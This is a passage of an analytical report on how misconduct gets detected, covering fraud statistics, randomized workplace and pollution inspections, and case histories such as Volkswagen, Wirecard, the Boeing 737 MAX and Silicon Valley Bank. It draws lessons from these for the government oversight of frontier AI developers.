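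The estimates ranged from 29% for securities fraud that auditors had exposed to 52% for misconduct that the SEC had acted on. The researchers' preferred figure is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. This figure rests partly on corrections to company accounts, which need not involve an intent to deceive. The researchers infer from it that about 10% of large listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year.

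The same data help show whether the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed hidden frauds or only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway. If it had only brought them forward, fewer frauds should have been left to find at those companies afterwards. But in 2004 to 2006, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. They conclude that the scrutiny had exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The result does not separate the effect of the new auditors from that of journalists and short sellers, so it supports closer scrutiny in general rather than any one source of it.

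Combining the two papers gives only rough estimates, because they used somewhat different sets of cases. Of every 100 frauds, about 67 never come to light. Companies reveal about 10 themselves, employees expose about 4, the media 3 and the SEC 1 or 2. On these figures, every group misses nearly all frauds, so oversight can depend heavily on outsiders even if they detect few cases.

### Whether complaints come from the right places

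Even a system that misses most violations could work tolerably if the tips it receives point to the worst offenders. US workplace law offers a test of this because officials rely heavily on complaints from workers. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compared complaints with compliance under two federal laws, one on minimum wages and overtime and the other on safety and health. Complaint rates varied greatly between industries, but compliance explained only a small part of complaint activity. An agency that follows complaints may therefore send its investigators to the wrong places.

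More recent evidence shows that workers report few violations to government agencies. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed workers in US shops and restaurants instead of relying on inspection records, which miss many violations when nobody complains. They found that 38% of workers had experienced violations. Of those who had, 26.5% complained, mainly to management, and 1.4% reported to a state or federal agency. Fear of retaliation helps explain why many did not complain. Complaints to the government were eight times as common where workers had a union.

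Tip counts could easily mislead AI oversight in the same way. Suppose one developer skips 40 required tests and its frightened staff report 1 of them, while another skips 10 and its more confident staff report 4. All five tips are true, but an enforcement office that goes by the number of tips will investigate the second company first, even though the first has broken the rules four times as often. Officials would need an independent check, such as a few random inspections, to discover that the first company is worse.

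AI engineers earn far more than shop workers and can probably find another job more easily, which might make them more willing to speak up. But most of a developer's staff may not know that a colleague skipped a test, whereas a restaurant worker knows when her own pay is short.

### Why fraud is easier to notice than a skipped test

Fraud moves money, which leaves records that people can compare. ACFE attributes about 5% of detections to the reconciliation of accounts and another 5% to the examination of documents. Attempts to conceal fraud create further evidence, such as the physical documents that fraudsters forged in 39% of cases. An AI developer that skips a test doesn't need to forge anything, because the skipped test produces no log and a vague sentence in the release report can hide the omission.

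Fraud also has victims and observers who deal with the company and stand to lose money. Customers and vendors supplied about a third of the tips in the ACFE sample, often because they were on the other side of the transaction. An AI developer's customers, by contrast, see only the finished model. Short sellers and analysts study a company because they expect the truth to affect its share price, and in the earlier study prices fell by about 20% on average around the day a fraud came to light. A skipped test that has hurt nobody may not move the price. If it doesn't, shareholders would have no reason to sue, and the violation would not enter a dataset built from their lawsuits.

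Short sellers, analysts, shareholders, law firms, clients and competitors, all of whom have a financial or commercial interest in the company, detected 60 of the 152 frauds in the table. Removing those cases leaves 92. The employees' share then rises from 17% to 28%, and the combined share of the SEC, industry regulators and other agencies rises from 20% to 33%, although the agencies detected no more frauds. Some of the 60 would no doubt have been detected another way. But if AI oversight lacks detectors like these and nobody replaces them, officials could account for a larger share of known violations simply because fewer violations become known.

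## Experiments on inspections, auditors and publicity

Experiments can estimate the effect of adding inspectors or losing a local newspaper better than records of who detected past violations can. If inspectors visit companies chosen at random, the visited and unvisited companies should otherwise be similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the inspections. The best evidence of this kind comes from factories and other workplaces, where injuries and pollution are common enough to measure.

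### Inspecting workplaces at random

Simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces would be misleading. Inspectors often come after an accident or a complaint, so the places they visit tend to be more dangerous to begin with. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, and the comparison would wrongly attribute that drop to an inspection made in the bad year.

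Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which allowed a better comparison. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar firms from the same industries and regions. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which makes injuries seem to rise.

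Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, with an interval from 8% to 51%. Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. The inspected firms were no more likely to close. Their employment grew by 2.7% relative to the comparison group, which could be chance, but the lower end of the interval is a fall of only about 0.5%. The sales estimate is much less precise and is consistent with a drop of 8%.

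The experiment was less well controlled than the paper's title suggests. The Department of Labor rates its causal evidence as moderate because the researchers never had the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names and had to construct the comparison group themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on the list. But the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between them less likely. The study also cannot measure how many firms became safer because they feared an inspection but never had one.

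### Auditors whom the polluter does not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, a court order requires certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. Plants chose their own auditors and often paid them less than it would have cost to take the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the system for 233 randomly chosen plants, while 240 others kept the old one. They made four changes:

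1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, nearly twice what plants under the old system paid on average and enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
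4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise measurements at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates in the air, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' figures sat just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. The reforms reduced this clustering but did not end it:

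| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Colleges' measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the reforms changed how the same firms behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

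Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, and nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The plants that reduced their pollution were the worst polluters, since only they had much to fear from an honest report.

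The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The changes also seem to depend on each other. Without re-checks, a higher fee only pays the auditor more for the same false report, and re-checks are less effective if the plant can still hire a lenient auditor the next year. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors in a longer one. Still, the board found the results convincing. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study, the board's revised scheme of 2015 included random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks.

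### More inspections or better-chosen ones

The same researchers also tested whether the board's own inspectors should visit more often. According to J-PAL, a research network that supports such experiments, they randomly assigned 481 of 960 plants to receive extra inspections. Each of the 481 got one extra inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. These plants received more than twice as many visits as the other 479.

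Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the extra random inspections raised compliance only slightly, because they turned up fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose themselves. When officials chose, they inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimate that an inspection chosen by officials reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a simulation fitted to the experiment's data, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random inspections did little.

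One likely reason random inspections worked in California but not in Gujarat is that the alternative to them was different. The comparison firms in California had gone at least two years without an inspection when the researchers selected them, so the study measured the effect of a visit against none. In Gujarat, inspectors were already going to the plants they suspected most, and the extra visits went largely to plants where they found nothing that the board punished severely. Better targeting might have helped in the United States as well. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper on US workplace inspections, used machine learning to predict where a visit would prevent the most injuries. It estimated that, for the same money, inspectors could avert 66% more injuries at the places they visit.

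Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that officials had poor information about which plants were polluting. Outsiders could supply some of what was missing. Suppose that ten of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can afford 20 inspections. Random visits would reach two of the ten on average. If neighbours and workers complain about 20 plants, including six of the ten, inspecting those 20 would reach six. But if the complaints covered only one of the ten, as might happen if workers at the worst plants were the most afraid to complain, random visits would work better.

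### Publicity and the press

In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers that received large fines for safety violations. According to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*, the threshold was $40,000, and the agency sent the releases to local media and trade publications. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that only the first gets a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to estimate how publicity affected other workplaces.

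After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much. The building-trade magazine JLC puts the improvement at 73% and reports that nearby workplaces improved more than they would have if OSHA had inspected each one. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared how their workers would react. The American Economic Association, which published the research, notes that the effect may weaken as unions lose power and local news outlets struggle.

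OSHA can publicise a violation only after an inspection has found it and the agency has imposed a fine, so an agency could not replace 210 inspections with publicity alone. The result is relevant to what an agency should do once it has proof of a serious violation, but it offers little guidance on how to look for the next one.

Newspapers can also publish what officials have not announced. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, found that after a local newspaper closed, violations at listed companies' local facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. They ruled out changes in the local economy, local fraud or the companies' own condition as the explanation. Newspapers do not close at random, so this evidence is weaker than a true experiment, but it bears on a common situation. The circulation of US local newspapers fell by nearly half over two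 decades, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in the paper.

The penalties show that officials still caught violators without the newspaper's help. The main loss to the town seems to have been deterrence, as managers had less reason to fear exposure. The true increase in misconduct may be larger than the recorded increase, because the authorities no longer received tips from the newspaper after it closed.

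A newspaper may also affect how hard officials pursue the cases they have. Researchers writing in the Columbia Journalism Review found that after a local newspaper closed, prosecutors were more likely to offer plea deals in corruption cases instead of taking them to trial. But they found no meaningful link between the number of corruption cases and either freedom-of-information requests or articles about officials, so reporters' digging may matter less than their presence in the courtroom. *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On* reports that, according to journalists, national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies do some of a local newspaper's work. Frontier developers already attract plenty of national coverage, so the closure of a local paper near their offices would probably change little.

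### When reporting costs the employee less

Unemployment benefits offer an indirect test of whether fear keeps employees quiet, because an employee who loses her job for reporting a danger suffers less if benefits are generous. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in these benefits. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as one would expect if fear had kept workers from complaining.

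Violations and penalties rose along with complaints, which suggests that the additional complaints were not baseless. The most likely explanation is that workers had known about real violations but had not reported them. The share of frauds that employees expose is therefore a poor measure of what employees know.

Rewards appear to have a similar effect. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines court decisions that made such suits more lucrative. After these decisions, people filed more suits, officials investigated for longer, and the government joined a larger percentage of the suits. The higher percentage suggests that the money did not simply attract weak cases. The study doesn't settle the theoretical worry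 that employees will let a fraud grow before they report it.

Neither study shows how much money it would take to persuade an AI researcher, for whom unemployment benefits are trivial compared with a salary, to blow the whistle. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, point to obstacles other than money: employees often have not heard of a regulator's whistleblowing programme, or doubt that the regulator will investigate.

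### Do inspectors and outsiders replace each other?

On balance, the evidence suggests that inspections and outside scrutiny make each other more effective, although publicity can also replace some inspections by making other companies comply without a visit. Safety complaints lead to penalties only if an agency has somebody to follow them up. Inspectors waste many visits when they lack information about where to go, and an inspection that ends in a private settlement does not deter neighbouring companies. In Gujarat, auditors' honest reports reduced pollution only where the regulator was known to punish it.

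This is an inference from separate studies, none of which measured how the effect of inspectors changes when outside scrutiny grows. The Gujarat researchers came close, because they ran their audit and inspection experiments at the same time and some plants took part in both. But their main pollution results for the audit reform exclude the plants that received extra inspections, so they do not show whether the two together reduced pollution by more than their separate effects combined.

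If the inference is right, a new AI office with a generous budget but no informants might spend its first years inspecting the wrong places, much as happened with the extra inspections in Gujarat.

### What would carry over to AI developers

Gujarat's board was responsible for about 20,000 plants. An AI office would have perhaps five or ten developers to watch and could visit all of them, but it would still have to choose which of the hundreds of tests, model versions and internal uses to examine at each one. Good information matters as much for that choice as for choosing which companies to visit, and an employee who names the right folder could save an inspector weeks.

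Random checks can still be useful on this smaller scale. An office could list 100 factual claims from developers' release reports and check 20 chosen at random. If three were false, the best estimate would be 15 false claims in the hundred, although the real number could easily be half or twice that. The estimate would not depend on complaints. Measuring whether inspections make AI safer would be far harder. The California researchers needed 818 firms, in industries where people get hurt every year, to detect a 9% fall in injuries. There are only a handful of AI developers, and if disasters are very rare, no experiment could detect an effect of that size.

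The figure of 210 inspections does not apply to AI either. One press release could reach many workplaces, whereas news of a violation at one AI developer can deter only a few others. The mechanism behind the figure may apply rather well, though, because developers compete for a small number of researchers and have good reason to worry about what their staff will think.

Paying auditors from a central fund and re-checking their work by surprise would make sense for AI too, where developers commonly negotiate terms with their own assessors. Re-checks are especially useful when a developer stands to gain millions from a favourable report. Deterring the developer takes an enormous fine, but an auditor who earns only a fee may tell the truth to protect a much smaller sum, unless the developer shares its gains. Random assignment makes such a deal harder to arrange, but few people are qualified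 to audit a frontier developer, and they need time to learn how it works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complex businesses for longer than a year. They also note that auditors have more reputation to lose in a concentrated market, but given recent US history, they doubt that this keeps reports honest without regulators.

Fast-changing technology is a bigger problem. A guard rail that a factory installs after an inspection will still be there five years later, which is part of why the California inspections were such good value. A developer may replace a model within months, and what an inspector learned about the old one may no longer apply. Inspections would have longer-lasting effects if they changed how a company tests its models, for example by making it impossible to release one without a complete log.

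The Gujarat re-checks worked because everyone agreed on how to measure particulates and what the limit was. Two competent teams testing an AI model can reach different conclusions about whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon, because they ask it different questions or give it different tools. Their disagreement would not prove that either had lied. But someone re-checking a company's work doesn't need an agreed measure of danger to find out whether the company ran a test it had promised.

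## Case histories from cars, finance, aviation and nuclear power

Experiments need hundreds of similar workplaces and frequent accidents, so they reveal little about rare failures at large organisations. The best evidence on those failures comes from a few famous cases that official inquiries have examined at length. The useful facts in each case are who had the legal right to look, who noticed the problem first, why officials had not, what turned suspicion into proof, and what changed afterwards.

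### Volkswagen: a test the cars could recognise

US regulators had ample access to Volkswagen's cars. Every vehicle sold in the country needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which also approves cars for its own state. The EPA tests a few dozen vehicles a year after they go on sale, choosing them partly at random and partly from complaints and manufacturers' data. These checks didn't reveal a problem because the official tests took place on rollers in a laboratory, and from the 2009 model year Volkswagen's diesels contained software that recognised the test and ran the emission controls fully only during it.

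The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the non-profit research group whose tests revealed the problem, was trying to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean, not looking for fraud. It thought that cars sold in the United States would prove this, and hired engineers at West Virginia University to test them. A timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of those engineers, dates the idea to November 2012 and the tests to spring 2013. The university received about $69,000, little more than a third of the budget it had proposed, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

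The engineers fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them around California. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that they also tested two of the three on rollers at CARB's laboratory. The Volkswagens were clean on the rollers, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

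These results justified suspicion, but high emissions can have innocent causes, and Volkswagen suggested several. In December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall to update the cars' software. CARB tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company explained itself only after CARB and the EPA made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels otherwise. Its engineers admitted the cheating on 3 September 2015, nearly sixteen months after the university finished its report. The EPA (2015) credited the researchers with having "raised questions" and credited itself and CARB with uncovering the software, which seems fair.

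The agencies then changed their tests. On 25 September the EPA began checking all 2015 and 2016 diesel models with procedures designed to catch such software. By 2 November, less than six weeks later, these tests had led to new allegations about larger engines in Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche cars, according to an EPA release reproduced by ScienceBlog. So officials had the laboratories, the legal powers and the will, but they had lacked a suitable test and a reason to devise one. An AI inspector who always ran the same published test could be fooled in much the same way.

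### Wirecard: a regulator that went after the critics

Two bodies split responsibility for checking the accounts of Wirecard, a large German payments company. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body, examined listed companies' accounts first and relied on their cooperation. BaFin, the state financial regulator, could take over if a company refused to cooperate or if BaFin seriously doubted FREP's work.

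The Wirecard scandal began to unfold in 2019 with a series of Financial Times reports based on information from whistleblowers (Byrne, 2020, *EU market watchdog finds key flaws in German supervisors’ Wirecard performance*). BaFin responded that February by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists, whom it suspected of helping short sellers manipulate the market. It did ask FREP to look at the accounts, but FREP had not finished when Wirecard collapsed in June 2020.

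The proof came from auditors. Wirecard had hired the accounting firm KPMG to rebut the allegations, but KPMG could not establish whether much of the reported business was real. Then EY, which had approved the company's accounts for years, refused to sign the latest ones because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion was in bank accounts in the Philippines. Wirecard conceded that the money probably did not exist. Gulf Times' *EU watchdog slams Germany for lapses in Wirecard fraud* reported that investigators suspected executives of defrauding creditors of €3.2 billion, and that the executives, including former chief executive Markus Braun, denied it.

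People often cite Wirecard as a case of a regulator that didn't want to know about wrongdoing, and a review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) partly supports this. The review criticised BaFin's independence from the government and from the companies it supervised. But it also found fault with how BaFin and FREP monitored the market and how FREP conducted examinations, which suggests a lack of skill as well. Because responsibility was split between BaFin and FREP, each could easily leave the matter to the other.

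BaFin's suspicion of short sellers was understandable, because people who profit from a falling share price have a motive to spread false rumours. But it wrongly treated that motive as a reason to doubt the story instead of checking whether the story was true. Confirming the balances with the Philippine banks would have been a far better test than investigating who had profited from the news.

Germany has since abolished the two-tier system and given BaFin all supervision of financial reporting, according to ESMA's follow-up review (reproduced by IEU Monitoring, 2024). ESMA also found that BaFin had become more independent. These changes make it harder for a regulator to pass a problem on to another body, but they don't guarantee that officials will take the next unwelcome newspaper story seriously.

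### The Boeing 737 MAX: company staff who certified for the state

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the right to examine any part of a new airliner's design. It has never had enough engineers to examine every part, and the law lets it delegate much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests while Boeing paid their salaries.

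The 737 MAX had a new system called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed thirteen minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people, and less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

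No outsider raised the alarm before the first crash, and it is hard to see who could have, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and most pilots did not know it existed. As early as 2012, some Boeing employees knew about a worrying simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system misfired. Congressional investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. They also concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety, and so avoided closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, as Good Morning America reported.

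A lack of staff explains why the FAA delegated the work, but not all of the agency's later decisions. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Investigators found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote that report, but the facts about the delegation are largely undisputed.

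Supporters of delegation argue that the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and that flying became extraordinarily safe under this system. Stephen Dickson, who led the FAA at the time, accepted that the system could be improved but denied that it was broken. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and prohibited Boeing's managers from interfering with them. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, Dickson's successor told Congress that the FAA had been too hands-off and had relied too much on checking paperwork. The agency put more of its own inspectors in Boeing's factories.

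A frontier developer's safety team is in a similar position to Boeing's delegated engineers. But Boeing could not sell the MAX until the FAA approved it, whereas California's law does not require a developer to get anyone's approval before releasing a model.

### Iraq and Iran: inspectors confined to declared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Until the 1990s, its inspectors mostly verified what governments had declared, by measuring the material at known sites and comparing it with the records. Iraq passed these inspections throughout the 1980s while secretly working to enrich uranium. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors regularly visited, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

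The programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. A defector and US intelligence helped them decide where to go. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in early July. The IAEA already had the power to request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never used that power for this purpose. Without outside information, it would not have known which site to name.

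In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Nobody has established publicly how the group knew. Many analysts suspect that an intelligence service told it, in which case the group did not discover the facilities itself. Under the rules Iran then followed, it did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building one in secret was not clearly a violation.

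IAEA inspectors supplied the proof. They reached Natanz in February 2003, but for months Iran refused to let them take samples at a workshop in Tehran. By the time it relented in August, it had renovated the building. The inspectors' swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with nuclear material it had not declared.

By then the IAEA had a stronger legal instrument, the Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997 in response to Iraq. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including centrifuge manufacture and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may go to any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and may take environmental samples elsewhere to resolve doubts. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. But it is voluntary, and Iran, which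 signed in December 2003, stopped applying it in early 2006.

Even with these powers, inspectors can't search a whole country, so they still need information about where to look. The comparison with AI is closest for models that a company uses internally. An inspector allowed to examine only the models a developer has announced would be much like the IAEA's inspectors at Tuwaitha, who could check one building thoroughly but couldn't enter the next.

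### Resident inspectors at nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by contrast, has inspectors working at nuclear plants every day. It began the programme in 1978 and stations at least two of these resident inspectors at each plant. They read the control room logs, watch repairs and tests, and check whether the plant has fixed known problems. Employees can also bring them safety concerns, which makes it easier for whistleblowers to come forward. To keep the inspectors independent, the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant staff and moves them on after seven years at most.

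In late 2024 the NRC had only 119 resident inspectors at 57 locations, about 4% of its staff, according to its *Benchmarking*. Including visits by specialists from regional offices, a typical two-reactor plant received 2,012 hours of routine inspection a year, roughly one person's annual working hours, according to King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*.

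Having inspectors on site did not prevent the worst near miss of recent decades. In March 2002 workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure cooling water. The acid had been corroding the lid for years, and the signs included rust-coloured deposits on the lid and filters that kept clogging. The NRC's inspectors knew about some of these signs but did not understand what they meant.

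Officials also had a chance to find the hole sooner. In 2001 cracks at similar reactors led the NRC to ask plants to check for the same fault by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision. The owner had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections of the lid, which it admitted in 2006 when it agreed to pay $28 million. Having inspectors on site was of limited use when they misread what they saw, the company misled their colleagues, and the officials who could close the plant hesitated.

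In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that will cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, while keeping at least two resident inspectors at every plant (NRC, 2026). The typical plant will get about 1,250 hours of inspection a year. King defends the cut by arguing that plants have become safer. Since 2000, the number of events each year that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60%, and since 2020 emergency reactor shutdowns have been roughly half as frequent as in the early 2000s.

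King also offers evidence that resident inspectors are more useful than visiting teams. Over ten years, NRC inspectors recorded 972 findings under the procedure for checking whether plants identify and fix their own problems. Only 12 were above the lowest level of significance. Inspectors found those 12 during daily work or when following up particular issues, and none during the team inspection held every two years.

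That is a good argument for keeping resident inspectors but a weaker one for cutting specialist inspections, because Davis-Besse showed that people can work beside a problem for years without recognising it. Yet specialist inspections bear much of the cut. Staff had proposed an annual 175-hour engineering inspection to replace inspections that averaged 280 hours a year. The commissioners decided to hold it only every three years (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*), which averages 58 hours a year, nearly 80% less than before. They also ordered a review after two years and left room to restore inspections if safety declines.

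Security inspections will change even more. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the reduction at 50% and explains that inspectors will eventually watch one mock attack that the plant organises, instead of running their own. The law firm adds that the next generation of reactors may have no resident inspectors.

Staffing is a further constraint. According to *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), the NRC lost a net total of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, or about one in six, judging by its size in 2024. Most of them retired voluntarily. Seven resident offices were below 90% staffed in 2025, although Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, describes this as an improvement on earlier years. Other agencies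 also struggle to fill such posts. The board that oversees defence nuclear sites keeps two residents at each of five sites, and in 2022 it stopped limiting how long they could stay because filling the posts was a higher priority.

### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners probably have the deepest access of any inspectors in ordinary commerce, which is why some proposals for AI oversight take them as a model. They see a bank's confidential records, question its managers, and can privately order it to fix a weakness before it breaks any rule. The Federal Reserve is one of several US bank supervisors, and staff at its twelve regional banks conduct most of its examinations, according to Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight*.

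Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed under this kind of supervision in March 2023. It had bought long-term securities that lost value as interest rates rose, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. On 8 March it announced a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

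Supervisors did not need a whistleblower to find problems at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as comparable banks. In the Fed's first review, Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, admitted that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve, 2023). A second review, by the consultancy Starling, found that supervisors knew or should have known about the serious weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the collapse (NBC Palm Springs, *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse*, 2026).

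The reviews disagree about what caused the delay. Barr blamed looser rules from 2019 and a shift towards less assertive supervision, as KQED reported. Starling found that the looser rules had not caused the delay. It pointed to a long-standing culture in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and to confusion about who could decide. Starling's findings call for caution because the Fed has not released the full report, and in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned the firm's ties to Randal Quarles, the official behind the looser rules. But the two explanations are compatible, because an examiner who senses that superiors want less assertive supervision has more reason to wait for certainty.

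Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, has changed who makes decisions and how quickly concerns reach senior officials, who now receive monthly reports of those still unresolved. The Fed is reorganising supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader, while examiners stay with their current banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026).

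Other changes may make examiners more hesitant. The Fed planned to withdraw some outstanding warnings and raise the standard for issuing new ones, according to Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws*. Bowman argues that examiners spend too much time on paperwork and too little on the main financial risks. Her argument has some merit, since a bank with 31 open warnings may overlook the two or three that matter. But people familiar with the division told Mint that supervisors had sidelined some examiners after banks complained to Bowman, and that other examiners had concluded they should not be tough.

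The Fed's supervision division in Washington is also due to shrink from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Finance News Network's *Federal Reserve to Shrink Supervision Division*. These posts are mainly at head office, so the figure does not measure how many examiners work in the field.

### The cases compared

The table sorts the cases by the three things officials may lack. The entries are judgements, and one could argue for a different main cause, especially for Wirecard and Davis-Besse.

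| Case | Who noticed first | Staff, skill or the right test | Legal access | Will to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | University researchers | Main cause | Adequate | Adequate |
| Wirecard | Journalists and their sources | Contributed | Contributed | Main cause |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No outsider before the first crash | Main cause | Adequate | Contributed |
| Iraq | A defector and intelligence services | Contributed | Main cause | Contributed |
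| Iran | An exile group, perhaps with help | Contributed | Main cause | Adequate |
| Davis-Besse | Repair workers, by accident | Main cause | Adequate | Contributed |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Supervisors | Contributed | Adequate | Main cause |

In four of the seven cases, officials already had the access they needed. A law giving inspectors access to AI developers' test logs would therefore remove one obstacle but could leave the others. Outsiders contributed most in the Volkswagen case, where their evidence reached agencies that were able and willing to check it. Wirecard's critics had good evidence too, but the regulator reported them to prosecutors.

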